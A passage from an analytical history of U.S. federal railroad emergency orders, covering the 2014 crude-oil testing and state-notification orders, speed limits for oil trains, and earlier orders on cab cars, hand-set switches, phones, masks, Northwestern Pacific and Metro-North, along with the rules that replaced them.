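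Refiners objected the same day. Charles Drevna, president of American Fuel & Petrochemical Manufacturers, asked how often companies had to test and how the order would affect transport capacity, the Oil & Gas Journal reported. He was also concerned about immediate effects on deliveries to refineries and wanted the department to publish the data from Operation Classification.

Foxx replaced the order on March 6. The new version required tests only for flash point and boiling point, the two measurements that determine the packing group. Offerors still had to comply with the ordinary rules on other dangers, such as corrosion, but the order no longer required a test for each. The original had also required offerors to keep records of their tests, but the binding sections of the amended order do not.

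The amended order required only that testing take place "within the reasonable, recent past" and often enough for the results to stay representative. Suppose a terminal loads a train every day with oil from the same wells. On the stricter reading of the original order, the terminal had to sample every train. Under the amended order, it could use last month's results if it was reasonably certain that they still described the oil. If it began buying from another field, it would probably have to test again, because the department wanted the frequency of testing to reflect when, where and at what temperature producers had extracted the oil.

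The amended order kept a more careful version of the restriction on Packing Group III. The press release had announced that the department would not accept that designation until further notice. Under the amended order, a company could still label oil as Packing Group III, so that the label stayed truthful, but had to transport it under the rules for group I or II. The order also forbade companies that ordinarily shipped crude oil under its usual classification to reclassify it "with the intent to circumvent" these requirements. Without that ban, a company could have reclassified some of its oil as a combustible liquid, a milder category to which the order did not apply.

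The refiners therefore got an answer about testing, but it did not include a number. The amended order also exempted oil offered or shipped on or before February 25, which removed any doubt about deliveries already on their way. It kept the restriction on tank cars, so it did not address the refiners' concern about capacity, and it did not include the data they had requested from Operation Classification. If the 3 percent estimate was right, the concern about capacity was exaggerated. The request for data was reasonable, because companies could not otherwise judge how strong the case against them was.

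The flexible wording made the order harder to enforce. A violation could cost up to $175,000 a day, but an inspector would have to show that a company's last test was not "recent" enough or no longer matched its oil. Canada had already issued a stricter rule, Protective Direction No. 31. It required anyone importing crude oil or offering it for transport to test its classification immediately, unless they had done so since July 7, 2013, and to give the regulator the results on request. Until they had tested the oil, they had to ship it by rail as Packing Group I. An inspector could check a test date much more easily than whether old results were still representative, and the Canadian rule made it expensive to delay testing.

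Foxx signed the amendment 11 days before the deadline for petitions against the original. An industry group and two legal commentators spotted the problem with testing frequency, so a draft sent out for comment would probably have exposed it. But the correction took only nine days, compared with 25 for the change to Emergency Order No. 28.

### Notices to the states about Bakken trains

On April 30, 2014, 17 cars of a CSX oil train derailed in Lynchburg, Virginia. One car broke open and the oil caught fire. About 350 people had to evacuate, and up to 30,000 gallons spilled into the James River. A week later, Foxx signed the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Emergency Restriction/Prohibition Order* (2014), which covered every railroad that carried 1,000,000 gallons or more of Bakken crude oil in a single train.

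That is about 35 tank cars. The department noted that the trains in the recent accidents had all carried more than 70 cars of oil. It also relied on a water-pollution law that requires onshore oil facilities to prepare spill plans, and it wanted to avoid burdening railroads over smaller risks. Because the order covered only Bakken crude above the threshold, it did not apply to a train with 30 cars of Bakken oil or one with 100 cars of any other oil.

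Each railroad had to write to the State Emergency Response Commission in every state where it ran these trains. The commissions supervise local planning for accidents with hazardous substances. In the letter, the railroad had to estimate how many such trains would pass through each county per week, identify the routes, describe the oil and the emergency response to it, and name a contact at the railroad. Railroads had to send an update before the number of trains through a county changed by 25 percent or more, for example from eight a week to ten.

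The railroads had 30 days to send the letters. After that, they could not run the trains in any state they had not notified. The department thus enforced a disclosure requirement through a conditional ban, a type of measure that the hazardous-materials statute permits.

It is less clear that disclosure could "abate" the hazard. The Secretary had found that repeated spills and fires were an imminent hazard, and notifying a state commission does not prevent derailments. The department answered that local firefighters usually reach an accident first and might not know that such trains came through their area. Better preparation can reduce deaths and injuries, so the order can plausibly count as reducing the hazard. But this is a broad reading of "abate", and it would allow a regulator to order almost any kind of emergency planning.

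The order was expected to take railroads far less time than Emergency Order No. 28. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Proposed Agency Information Collection Activities* (2014) estimated that it would affect 47 railroads and take 3,778 hours a year, almost all of it for 120 initial notices at 30 hours each. FRA's first estimate for Emergency Order No. 28 had been nearly two million hours.

On the same day, FRA and PHMSA issued a nonbinding safety advisory urging companies to ship Bakken oil in the strongest cars available and to avoid older DOT-111 cars where possible, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *U.S. DOT Takes New Emergency Actions as Part of Comprehensive Strategy* (2014). Earthjustice, an environmental law organization, petitioned a court after the department failed to answer a request for an emergency order banning Bakken crude from DOT-111 cars. The railroad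 statute lets only endangered railroad employees sue for an emergency order, so Earthjustice instead argued that the department had unreasonably delayed its answer. A ban would have been far more disruptive than either 2014 order. The department estimated in August 2014 that more than 50,000 older DOT-111 cars without an outer steel jacket were carrying crude oil or ethanol.

### Who could read the notices

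The notification order contained no promise of confidentiality, and railroads soon worried that states would release their notices to the public. Within a month, the department published guidance saying that the information was only for people with a "need-to-know", such as emergency planners, and that railroads could ask states for reasonable confidentiality agreements first. But state agencies now held the notices, and they have to follow their own public-records laws. Journalists and environmental groups across the country requested the notices, and most states decided they had to release them, according to comments by conservation groups cited in the Yale Journal on Regulation's *Asking An Agency to Make A Silk Purse*.

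The Maryland official who dealt with the railroads had signed a confidentiality agreement with them, Route Fifty (2014) reported. When the state prepared to release the notices anyway in July 2014, Norfolk Southern and CSX sued to stop it. Baltimore judge Lawrence Fletcher-Hill ruled against them in August 2015 because he was not persuaded that disclosure would harm their security or business. It was the first court decision to recognize the public's right to see the notices, according to Tate in *Maryland Judge Orders Release of Reports on Oil Train Safety*. The judge then suspended his order until September to give the railroads time to consider an appeal, the Oil & Gas Journal's *Judge* (2015) noted. Tate (2015) wrote in *Held up in court for a year, Maryland oil train reports outdated* that the documents were "badly out of date" when the news organization McClatchy received them, more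 than a year after asking.

The two main railroad associations also asked the department to withdraw the order. In August 2014 they argued that competitors could use the routes to identify a railroad's customers, that the information was sensitive for security reasons, and that the order was unnecessary because railroads already gave emergency agencies a list of at least the 25 most common hazardous materials passing through their communities under an industry protocol. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Information Collection Supporting Justification* rejected these arguments. The protocol was voluntary, an agency had to request the list in writing, and Bakken oil might not make the top 25. After consulting the Department of Homeland Security, the transportation department had also concluded that the notices fit none of the 15 categories of information that federal rules protect for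 security reasons. The associations had not documented any harm from disclosure, and any claim of business secrecy would depend on each state's law.

PHMSA's tank-car rule, published on May 8, 2015, would have replaced the notices with a system requiring officials to request the information from a railroad or a fusion center, a joint government office that shares intelligence about crime and terrorism. PHMSA wanted to avoid the "negative security and business implications" of wide disclosure. Emergency responders, local governments, conservation groups and eight senators raised concerns, according to Earthjustice, which appealed against the change. On May 28, PHMSA (2015) announced that the emergency order would stay in force while it considered a permanent version, and that it now "fully" supported public disclosure as far as state, local and tribal law allowed. In July, FRA reminded railroads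 by letter that the order still applied and that it would keep making spot checks, according to Progressive Railroading's *FRA reminds railroads to heed crude-related emergency order* (2015).

Congress settled part of the dispute in December 2015, in the Fixing America's Surface Transportation Act. The act required notices to the state commissions for "high-hazard flammable trains", a category not limited to Bakken oil. It also required the department to establish "security and confidentiality protections" against release to unauthorized people. PHMSA issued the permanent rule in February 2019, almost five years after the emergency order. The rule added only one protection, which required railroads to mark any information they believed was sensitive and exempt from disclosure, and the states would still decide what to release.

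Union Pacific challenged this as no protection at all, but the D.C. Circuit ruled against it two to one in *Union Pacific Railroad Company v. Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration* (2020). Judge Stephen Williams, writing for the majority, reasoned that the marks would help prevent accidental disclosure and that Union Pacific had offered "not a mote of evidence" that anyone could exploit the county totals. The company could have tested whether a rival could identify a customer from the totals, but it had not. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the company did not need such evidence, because Congress had already decided that the information deserved federal protection and the agency had left that protection to the states, as before.

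The dissent's reading of the statute is rather convincing, because a railroad could have marked its notices as confidential without any rule. The railroads had a weak case on the facts, since after years of notices they had not identified a single customer lost because of them. The trouble began with the emergency order, because the department expected secrecy but wrote nothing into the order to secure it, and states with open-records laws were likely to receive requests for the notices. Comments on a draft order would almost certainly have raised the problem before any railroad sent a notice.

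### A speed limit in high-threat urban areas

Railroads had already agreed to slow some oil trains. An AAR protocol limited trains with 20 or more loads of hazardous material to 50 mph. In January 2014, Foxx met railroad and oil companies to discuss crude oil safety, and on February 21 he asked AAR's members to commit to further steps, including lower speeds, better brake signaling, route analyses, more inspections of track and equipment, and money for training firefighters. By May, all of the largest railroads had agreed. They would limit trains with large amounts of crude oil to 40 mph in "high-threat urban areas" if the trains included at least one older DOT-111 car. The Transportation Security Administration had listed these areas, each made up of one or more cities and a 10-mile buffer around them. The railroad BNSF later limited such trains to 35 mph in large municipal areas.

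Three more derailments followed in early 2015. A train spilled about 53,000 gallons of ethanol near Dubuque, Iowa. Twenty-eight cars of a crude oil train derailed near Mount Carbon, West Virginia, leaking almost 379,000 gallons and forcing about 300 people to evacuate. Twenty-one oil cars derailed near Galena, Illinois, and a fire broke out.

On April 17, the Federal Railroad Administration responded with Emergency Order No. 30, *Emergency Order Establishing a Maximum Operating Speed of 40 mph* (2015). Railroads had until April 24 to put the limit into effect in all high-threat urban areas. It applied to trains with at least 20 loaded tank cars of flammable liquid in an unbroken block, or at least 35 in the whole train. At least one of the loaded cars also had to be a DOT-111, a category that included the CPC-1232, the stronger version the industry adopted in 2011. For example, a train carrying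 ethanol in 30 DOT-111s could keep its normal speed if they were scattered among other freight, but had to slow to 40 mph if 20 of them stood together.

FRA thus extended the railroads' voluntary limit to ethanol as well as crude oil, to trains made up of the newer CPC-1232 cars, and to railroads that had not agreed to it. All the cars in the West Virginia and Illinois accidents were CPC-1232s without jackets, so the voluntary limit would not have applied to those trains even in a city.

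A train's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed, so a train at 40 mph has (40/50)², or 64 percent, of the energy it has at 50 mph. FRA therefore expected the order to reduce the energy in a derailment by 36 percent. It also cited research in which higher speeds made punctures more likely.

But the three accidents that prompted the order all happened below its 40 mph limit, at about 24 mph in Iowa, 33 mph in West Virginia and 23 mph in Illinois. FRA acknowledged that such accidents had occurred below 40 mph, but argued that a lower speed would still make an urban derailment less destructive. Lower speeds probably do reduce punctures. But the West Virginia derailment punctured only two cars, while heat tore open 13, and the Illinois derailment punctured none, while heat tore open seven. Lower speeds do little to protect a car already in a fire, though insulation and stronger steel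 might.

FRA had considered lower limits but feared that they would delay freight and passenger trains, cause more trains to stop on main track or move in and out of sidings, and lead shippers to add trains to make up for slower deliveries, each of which could create new risks. The concern is sensible, but FRA gave no figures to support it in the order, and BNSF's 35 mph rule suggests that a somewhat lower limit was workable for at least one very large railroad.

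FRA found "gaps" in the existing rules, as it had in Emergency Order No. 28. The word was more accurate this time, because the specific limits on oil trains came from industry promises that FRA could not enforce.

The public had also had a chance to comment on this limit, which was one of three options in the tank-car rule that PHMSA proposed in August 2014 (Chemical Facility Security News, 2015). The other two would have applied a 40 mph limit everywhere or in areas with more than 100,000 people. The final version of the rule had been under White House review since February 5, and FRA wrote the order to end automatically when the rule took effect.

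That rule, PHMSA's *Enhanced Tank Car Standards and Operational Controls for High-Hazard Flammable Trains* (2015), appeared three weeks after the order. It set standards for stronger tank cars and limited high-hazard flammable trains to 50 mph everywhere. The U.S. Department of Transportation announced that the 40 mph limit in high-threat urban areas would remain for trains with any car that did not meet the new standards, so a company could avoid that limit by using only cars that did. Railroads had to weigh at least 27 factors when choosing routes. The rule also required electronically controlled brakes, which the railroad industry opposed.

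### A test, a disclosure and an operating limit

| | Testing order | Notification order | Emergency Order No. 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed by | Secretary Foxx | Secretary Foxx | Acting Administrator Feinberg |
| Date | February 25, 2014; amended March 6 | May 7, 2014 | April 17, 2015 |
| Legal power | Hazardous materials | Hazardous materials | Railroad |
| Who had to act | Offerors of crude oil in rail tank cars | Railroads with 1,000,000 gallons or more of Bakken crude in a train | Railroads with 20 flammable-liquid cars in a block, or 35 in a train, and at least one DOT-111 |
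| Main demand | Test the oil and use the stricter packing rules | Tell state commissions about routes and traffic | Stay at or below 40 mph in high-threat urban areas |
| Time to comply | None | 30 days | 7 days |

The speed limit was the easiest of these demands to enforce, because an inspector needed only the train's speed, location and cargo. The notices were nearly as easy to check, since FRA could ask for copies and compare them with the traffic. The duty to test was the hardest to enforce, because each company decided when its old results were no longer good enough. But testing could reveal something nobody knew, whereas the railroads already knew their own routes and speeds.

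Each order also built on what companies were already supposed to do or had agreed to do. Offerors had a legal duty to classify their oil, railroads were already sharing some information with emergency agencies, and the largest railroads had accepted a 40 mph limit for some trains. This made the orders quick to write and fairly cheap to follow, and the new obligations fell mostly on companies that had done less than the rest. Replacing or rebuilding tens of thousands of tank cars would have cost far more and taken years, and the department left that to the 2015 rule.

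## Earlier industry-wide railroad orders and the rules that replaced them

FRA issued emergency orders to the whole railroad industry long before Lac-Mégantic. Emergency Order No. 20 (1996) covered passenger trains with a passenger car in front, No. 24 (2005) covered hand-operated track switches, and No. 26 (2008) covered phones. A later order on face masks, No. 32 (2021), never led to a permanent rule.

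By October 2025 the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) had numbered 34 emergency orders, not counting the 2014 crude-oil orders, which the Secretary signed. Many of the 34 name a single railroad. Of Nos. 21 through 26 on FRA's list, three stopped trains on one railroad's track or bridge, one banned tank cars with a particular part, and only Nos. 24 and 26 set working practices for railroads in general. Nos. 33 and 34 also applied to one railroad each. No. 33 shut down a short railroad in Oklahoma and Kansas (Federal Register, 2024). No. 34, which appears to be the most recent, followed fires on Philadelphia-area commuter trains (Federal Register, *Emergency Order Establishing Additional Requirements for Ensuring the Safe Operation*, 2025).

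### Passenger trains with a passenger car in front

On February 9, 1996, two New Jersey Transit trains collided almost head-on near Secaucus, killing both engineers and a passenger. A week later, a Maryland commuter train apparently ran past a stop signal at Silver Spring and hit an Amtrak train, killing three crew members and eight passengers. In each collision, one of the trains had a "cab car", a passenger car with a driving compartment, in front and its locomotive pushing from the rear. A cab car is lighter than a locomotive, so its passengers are in more danger if it hits something heavy.

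The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) announced Emergency Order No. 20, *Emergency Order Requiring Enhanced Operating Rules and Plans for Ensuring the Safety*, on February 20, four days after the second collision, and it took effect just after midnight. FRA conceded in the order that it had "no evidence" that these trains had more than their share of accidents, and they protect passengers better when another train hits them from behind. It based its case on how severe a frontal collision could be, and listed four earlier accidents, the first in 1981. As with parked trains in 2013, the danger had existed for years before the order.

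The main rules applied to trains running faster than 30 mph with passengers in the leading car, on lines that had neither signal displays in the cab nor an automatic system to stop the train. One rule addressed what had probably gone wrong at Silver Spring. The engineer had passed a signal that meant "be prepared to stop at the next one", made a station stop, and then accelerated to about 63 mph, perhaps having forgotten the signal. The rule required an engineer who stopped or slowed below 10 mph between signals to stay ready to stop until the next signal was in view and showed that the train could proceed.

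Engineers also had to call out restrictive signals to another crew member. That crew member had to repeat them back and, if the engineer did not respond properly, stop the train if necessary. Railroads had ten days to adopt both rules and another 30 days to explain them to every engineer and conductor in person. All commuter and intercity passenger railroads, whatever their speed or equipment, had 60 days to mark their emergency windows and test a sample of them.

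The order also required each passenger authority that used such trains to send FRA an "interim system safety plan" within 45 days. The plan had to review operating rules, crew schedules, road crossings and any equipment the railroad could add quickly, and to state when passengers could ride in the leading car. The order included crew schedules because the engineer who missed the signals in the New Jersey accident had been working the second part of a night split shift, a practice New Jersey Transit abandoned afterward. Each authority had to let riders and employee representatives comment on proposals that might affect service.

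FRA wanted the plans partly to help it decide what to do next. It wrote that it could amend the order at any time and, depending on what it learned, might bar some railroads from carrying passengers in the leading car on lines without the extra signal protection. This ban would have been much more disruptive than the first set of rules, which FRA imposed at once while it collected the information it would need to justify stricter ones. Under the 2013 order on parked trains, by contrast, FRA saw a railroad's plan only if it asked for it.

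The first amendment came nine days later and mostly made the order more precise. On February 26 officials met with 16 commuter rail authorities, Amtrak and a union, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Peña Announces Issuance of Passenger Railroad Safety Measures* (1996) and the press releases that followed it. Three days later FRA limited the rule on delayed trains to track leading up to places where trains can cross or change tracks. The original version had also slowed trains where the kind of collision it was meant to prevent could not happen. FRA also added a 40 mph limit and required warning signs. Its administrator, Jolene Molitoris, said FRA should not impose emergency rules "unless they clearly focus on the matters giving rise to such an emergency".

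One clarification required the sample of windows to give 95 percent confidence that 100 percent of the windows were safe. Taken literally, that would mean testing about 95 percent of them, because a smaller sample would have more than a 5 percent chance of missing a single bad window.

FRA intended to include these measures in two rules it was already developing, one on passenger equipment and one on emergency preparedness. In November 1994, Congress had set deadlines for the equipment standards, and FRA planned to finish the first of those standards in 1997.

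After a series of freight accidents, the largest freight railroads promised Molitoris on February 22, without an FRA order, that they would fit trains in mountain territory with devices that can apply the emergency brakes from both ends. They agreed to do this by mid-December 1996, a year before the deadline Congress had set.

### Switches that crews set by hand

A switch either keeps a train on the main track or sends it onto a siding. On lines without signals, crews often set switches by hand, and the next crew may not discover that a switch is wrong until their train reaches it. Safety depends on the last crew remembering to set the switch back. A crew had not set one back before the chlorine accident at Graniteville on January 6, 2005, which killed nine people, injured 630 and forced 5,400 to evacuate.

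On January 10, two days after a similar accident in California, FRA responded by issuing Safety Advisory 2005-01, which recommended that crew members communicate better with each other about switches. Several railroads had already tightened their own rules, and FRA wanted to give the others a chance to do the same while it wrote a regulation. It warned that it might do more if the accidents continued.

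Another accident happened in Alabama the next day, but the only one between then and July was a minor one in Tennessee. FRA credited the advisory with a respite of nearly six months. There were eight such accidents in 2004, and at that rate we would expect about four in that period. If accidents happen independently, one or none would occur by chance about one time in ten, so the advisory may have achieved less than FRA thought.

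Two accidents followed in July, but FRA chose not to find an emergency because the results were minor. Three serious accidents came between August 19 and September 15, and the last, at Shepherd, Texas, killed an engineer. FRA signed Emergency Order No. 24 on October 19, 286 days after Graniteville but only 34 days after Shepherd. In the Federal Register's *Emergency Order Requiring Special Handling, Instruction and Testing of Railroad Operating Rules* (2005), the agency concluded that the advisory had "lost its effectiveness" and that a second one might bring only another temporary pause.

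The advisory was also legally weak because the duty to reset a switch came from the railroads' own operating rules. FRA found it inadequate to rely on those rules "without a Federal enforcement mechanism". The order provided one, with penalties of up to $27,000. FRA still issues advisories where it has other means of enforcement. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Safety Advisory 2026-01; Restricted Speed* (2026) responded to seven accidents by reminding railroads to follow speed restrictions, a subject federal regulations already covered.

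FRA's claim of a "sharply rising" trend was partly right. Railroads had reported no more than three of these accidents a year from 2000 through 2003, then eight in 2004 and nine by October 2005. But FRA also cited 10 deaths and 640 injuries in 2005, and nine of those deaths and 630 of those injuries came from one punctured chlorine car at Graniteville.

FRA considered limiting the order to railroads with recent accidents. It decided against this because the nine accidents in 2005 had involved four major railroads and four smaller ones, and similar accidents had occurred on five other small railroads since 2000. Working practices were also similar across the country, and many railroads had inexperienced employees.

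The order turned a single act of memory into a series of checks. Suppose a crew moves its train off the main track into a siding on a line without signals:

- The crew member who sets the switch radios the engineer from beside it, giving its name, location and position. The engineer has to acknowledge this before the train moves.
- The crew records when it moved the switch and when it set it back on a "Switch Position Awareness Form". The engineer initials each entry, and the conductor signs the completed form.
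- The crew reports to the dispatcher that the switch is back in its normal position. The dispatcher has to confirm this, and that the engineer and conductor have initialed the form, before clearing the crew's authority over the track.

Railroads also had to train everyone who handled these switches and test them on the rules. They had until November 22 to finish.

A railroad was exempt without having to apply if all its switches of this kind had protection that FRA listed, such as signals showing their position or a rule that trains must approach them prepared to stop. FRA therefore did not have to review petitions it already knew it would grant.

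FRA estimated that 685 railroads and 100,000 employees would spend 106,250 hours complying with the order. Instructing each employee for an hour would take 100,000 of those hours, and the forms would take about 1,000 hours a year.

Railroads and unions sent informal comments, and the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) published answers to their questions before it had finished amending the order, so that they could use the answers sooner. The amendment, FRA's *Emergency Order No. 24* (2005), clarified the order and expanded the relief from it. Because the changes only added flexibility, FRA (2005) kept the November 22 deadline. A railroad that had already followed the original version did not have to change anything, which matters when companies have spent a month retraining their staff.

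FRA had hoped to propose a permanent rule in 2006 and finish it soon afterward. The final rule took effect on April 14, 2008, and replaced the order.

### Phones and other electronic devices

FRA had known about the risk from phones for years before it restricted their use. In May 2002 a coal train near Clarendon, Texas, failed to wait for another train and hit it head-on, killing an engineer. The coal train's engineer had been on the phone with a relative. The NTSB blamed the call and recommended that FRA regulate phone use.

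On May 26, 2004, FRA wrote to the NTSB that the railroads' own rules were enough. One week earlier, two freight trains had collided near Gunter, Texas, killing another engineer. Investigators later found that the crews had made or received 25 calls while their trains were moving that afternoon, and only three were about work. Instead of writing its own rule, FRA began working with railroads on "best practices." By May 2008, a working group of its advisory committee was refining a draft safety advisory.

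On September 12, 2008, a Metrolink commuter train hit a freight train head-on at Chatsworth, California, killing 25 people. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported that a text message was sent from the Metrolink engineer's phone within 30 seconds of the accident. Nineteen days after the collision, on October 1, the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) signed Emergency Order No. 26. In the FRA's *Boardman On Restricting Improper Use of Electronic Devices by Railroad Workers* (2008), its administrator said an NTSB announcement that day had made clear that the FRA must act immediately.

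But FRA had already discussed a draft of the order with the working group on September 25 and 26, and it reported receiving "much valuable input". The discussion caused little delay, since it took two days and the working group already knew the subject well.

The Federal Railroad Administration's *Emergency Order To Restrict On-Duty Railroad Operating Employees' Use of Cellular Telephones* (2008) drew on accident investigations, research on car drivers and observations by FRA staff. One official was interviewing a candidate for an inspector's job by phone when he heard a train horn and learned that the candidate was driving a locomotive. Inspectors had also caught employees watching DVDs on locomotives. FRA had no studies of distracted locomotive engineers, but research had linked phone use to a fourfold increase in the risk of a car crash, and the comparison is reasonable.

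FRA formally found that employees were "increasingly" using devices in violation of railroad rules, but it gave no count to show an increase. Its examples show that the practice was common enough that inspectors kept finding it, but not that it was becoming more common. The statute requires an unsafe practice and doesn't require FRA to show that the practice is growing.

Employees had to turn off personal devices and remove earpieces on a moving train, or when any crew member had to be on the ground or ride equipment during switching. At other times on duty, they could use a personal device only for voice calls. Engineers could not use phones supplied by the railroad while their train was moving, but another crew member in the cab could for authorized business if the whole crew agreed it was safe. FRA allowed exceptions for emergencies, radio failures, reading a digital rulebook and checking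 the time. It also barred managers from testing engineers by calling them while they were driving.

Some of the order's distinctions were awkward. An employee could not photograph a damaged rail with a personal digital camera, because taking a photo was not a voice call, but the order did not clearly forbid using a film camera.

The order took effect on October 27, which gave railroads 26 days to prepare. On September 27, 2010, FRA published the permanent rule, the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Restrictions on Railroad Operating Employees' Use of Cellular Telephones* (2010), which codified most of the order and took effect on March 28, 2011. Railroads had to train their crews before that date, and the order stayed in force until then, as SMART Union's *FRA to make cell phone ban permanent* explained to members.

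### Face masks

Emergency Order No. 32 addressed COVID-19, a danger that railroads had not created. On January 29, 2021, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) ordered people to wear masks on public transportation. The emergency order, effective March 1, required employees in freight and passenger operations under FRA's jurisdiction to wear masks.

FRA tied the order's duration to decisions by other agencies. The order would end if, for example, the CDC changed or withdrew its own order or the Secretary of Health and Human Services withdrew the declaration of a public health emergency. When the CDC relaxed its approach to masks outdoors in June 2021, FRA adjusted too, without formally amending the order. Its *Statement of Enforcement Discretion Regarding FRA's Emergency Order Requiring Face Mask Use* (2021) explained how it would enforce the existing text.

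On April 18, 2022, a federal judge in Florida struck down the CDC's order because it exceeded the CDC's powers under public-health law. The next day, FRA announced that it would not enforce Emergency Order No. 32 "at this time" (Luczak, 2022, *Federal Judge Halts Mask Mandate for Transportation, DOJ Appeals*). FRA's order had lasted almost 14 months.

The court had struck down only the CDC's order. FRA's order rested on the railroad statute, so FRA could perhaps have argued that it survived, but FRA had relied so heavily on the CDC's judgment that this would have been hard to defend. FRA's wording also left room to resume enforcement if the government won its appeal. Relying on the CDC's findings let FRA act in a field where it had little expertise, but it also allowed a successful lawsuit against the CDC to end a railroad order.

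### Why the permanent rules took so long

| Order | Time from event to order | Changes and consultation | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No. 20, cab cars | 4 days after Silver Spring | Amended after 9 days | FRA planned two rules, with the first equipment standards due in 1997 |
| No. 24, switches | 286 days after Graniteville, 34 after Shepherd | Amended after informal comments | Rule took effect April 14, 2008 |
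| No. 26, phones | 19 days after Chatsworth | Working group discussed a draft before signing | Rule took effect March 28, 2011 |
| No. 32, masks | 31 days after the CDC's order | FRA adjusted enforcement in June 2021 | No permanent rule; FRA stopped enforcement April 19, 2022 |

The permanent rules that replaced Emergency Orders Nos. 24 and 26 both happened to take effect 908 days, or about 30 months, after the orders were signed. The rule that replaced No. 28 took effect after about 26 months.

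Starting work on a subject before the emergency order did not save much time in replacing the order with a rule. FRA's advisory committee began working on switches five months before FRA signed No. 24, and the working group it formed on switches had been discussing phones for a year before No. 26. Having the rule already written did help, as with the 2015 speed limit for oil trains. PHMSA published the rule that replaced it within three weeks because the text was already at the White House for review.

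FRA included switches in a broader rule on accidents caused by human error, which also contained guidance on remote-controlled locomotives, although it could have written a short regulation about switches alone. Employees therefore kept filling in switch forms under an emergency order while FRA and its committee settled other questions.

FRA also chose to develop these rules through its advisory committee. It argued that this produces better rules and faster compliance, but acknowledged that reaching consensus takes many meetings. Giving companies time to prepare adds further delay. FRA published the phone rule and the 2015 rule on parked trains about two years after the orders they replaced, but it gave railroads six months to prepare for the phone rule and 60 days for the parked-train rule. That is most of the reason the phone rule took effect 30 months after its order and the parked-train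 rule 26 months after its own.

The orders probably reduced the pressure on FRA to finish the rules. Once railroads were following No. 24 or No. 26, a late rule left no gap in protection. Neither order had an expiry date, so FRA could keep the requirements in force without finishing the rule.

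## Orders aimed at one railroad or one make of equipment

An order addressed to one railroad, or to every owner of one design of equipment, disrupts fewer companies than an industry-wide order. But a regulator that chooses either has to know which railroads or equipment pose the danger.

### A railroad that did not make its repairs

The Northwestern Pacific Railroad carried mostly timber and wood products on a line in northern California that FRA described as 286 miles long. FRA signed Emergency Order No. 21 on November 25, 1998. The order took effect two days later and stopped every train on the line except work trains making repairs, which could run at up to 10 mph.

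By then FRA had tried most of its milder enforcement measures. In 1990 it had issued Emergency Order No. 14, which barred passengers and restricted hazardous materials on part of the line. In June 1997 the railroad's managers signed an agreement to carry out 11 repair and training measures, and a year later they had completed three. FRA then turned most of the agreement into a compliance order. When FRA inspectors returned in the fall of 1998, they found that the railroad had dropped a 24-class course for its track inspectors after two classes, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Northwestern Pacific Railroad; Emergency Order to Prevent Operation of Trains* (1998). The railroad was also still hauling hazardous materials over substandard track near bridges and roads, which the compliance order had forbidden.

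The warning signals did not work at 32 of the railroad's 127 signaled crossings, and many had been out for months. Tests were overdue at all 127. Train crews were supposed to stop and flag down traffic wherever a signal was out, but inspectors found one crew that had not. One crossing in Petaluma carried 22,000 vehicles a day. The two employees who maintained the signals had no written standards or proper test equipment. On the southern part of the line, inspectors counted 298 track defects, 254 of them in the crossties that keep the rails the right distance apart. On the northern part, the railroad had often repaired flood damage with plastic or rubber drainage pipes, which work trains quickly crushed.

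FRA could have closed only the worst sections, but it closed the whole line because the railroad's "past pattern of failure" had persuaded it not to rely on the company's cooperation anywhere. The railroad's record was a little more mixed than that, since it had obeyed Emergency Order No. 14 for eight years by not running the forbidden traffic. It failed when it had to pay for repairs, train people, or sort permitted shipments from forbidden ones. A total ban required none of this, and anyone beside the track could see whether the railroad was obeying it. Closing the northern end also disrupted little traffic, because floods had already stopped trains on most of it.

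The order set ten conditions for reopening. The railroad could reopen one section at a time once it had met the system-wide conditions, such as training its track inspectors and writing a 12-month maintenance plan. FRA promised to inspect within 30 days of hearing that the work was done, respond within seven more days, and list anything still missing. Corrective action orders to pipeline operators work similarly.

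The order made clear how the company could get relief, but a closed railroad has no revenue to spend on crossties. The Federal Emergency Management Agency had agreed to pay $1 million, and only for flood damage. Regular freight service did not return to part of the southern section until 2011, and the line north of Willits never reopened, even though FRA had written the order to force repairs.

### Metro-North and the curve at Spuyten Duyvil

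On December 1, 2013, a Metro-North commuter train entered a curve in the Bronx at about 82 mph, where the limit was 30. The derailment killed four people and injured more than 60. FRA issued Emergency Order No. 29 five days later.

Metro-North's trains had automatic train control, a system that slows or stops a train if the engineer ignores a signal. But the railroad had not programmed it to enforce the lower speed limits at places like this curve. The engineer was also normally alone in the cab, so no one else was there to brake if the engineer didn't.

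Emergency Order No. 29 gave Metro-North until December 10 to list every place on its main track where the speed limit fell by more than 20 mph. By then it also had to have a second qualified employee in the cab, or right beside it, well before a train reached each of these places. By December 31 it had to submit a plan, with target dates, for reprogramming its signals. FRA gave itself 30 days to approve or reject the plan, and the second employee had to stay until the reprogramming was complete. Approval was practical because FRA had only one plan to read, which was not the case under Emergency Order No. 28.

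FRA justified the order partly by three other accidents on Metro-North's tracks since May. A passenger train derailed at Bridgeport, Connecticut, and a second train hit it; investigators found broken joint bars there. At West Haven, a trainee controller apparently removed the protection from track where people were working, and a train killed one of them. A CSX freight train derailed near Spuyten Duyvil in July. The NTSB (2014) was also worried by four serious accidents in seven months. FRA had already added inspections and audits after the Bridgeport crash, as the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Federal Railroad Administration Issues Emergency Order to Metro-North Railroad on Speed Restrictions* (2013) noted.

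This history justified examining Metro-North as a whole, which FRA did in early 2014 with 14 teams of specialists over 60 days. However, FRA did not report that speed had played a part in any of the three earlier accidents, so they were a poor reason to confine the rules on curves to Metro-North. The danger FRA had identified was a signal system that did not enforce speed limits at curves, and other railroads could have the same problem.

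On December 10, the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) sent those railroads only advice. Its *Operational Tests and Inspections for Compliance with Maximum Authorized Train Speeds* (2013), also known as Safety Advisory 2013-08, recommended that they discuss the derailment with their crews, teach the importance of speed limits, remind employees of the federal rule against speeding, consider testing them more often, and encourage better communication in the cab. It did not recommend listing their curves, reprogramming their signals or adding a second person, the three things FRA had just ordered Metro-North to do.

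### Amtrak, seventeen months later

On May 12, 2015, an Amtrak train from Washington to New York entered a curve at Frankford Junction in Philadelphia at about 106 mph, though the limit was 50. Eight people died and more than 200 were injured. The NTSB concluded a year later that the engineer had lost track of where the train was, probably because of an emergency involving another train.

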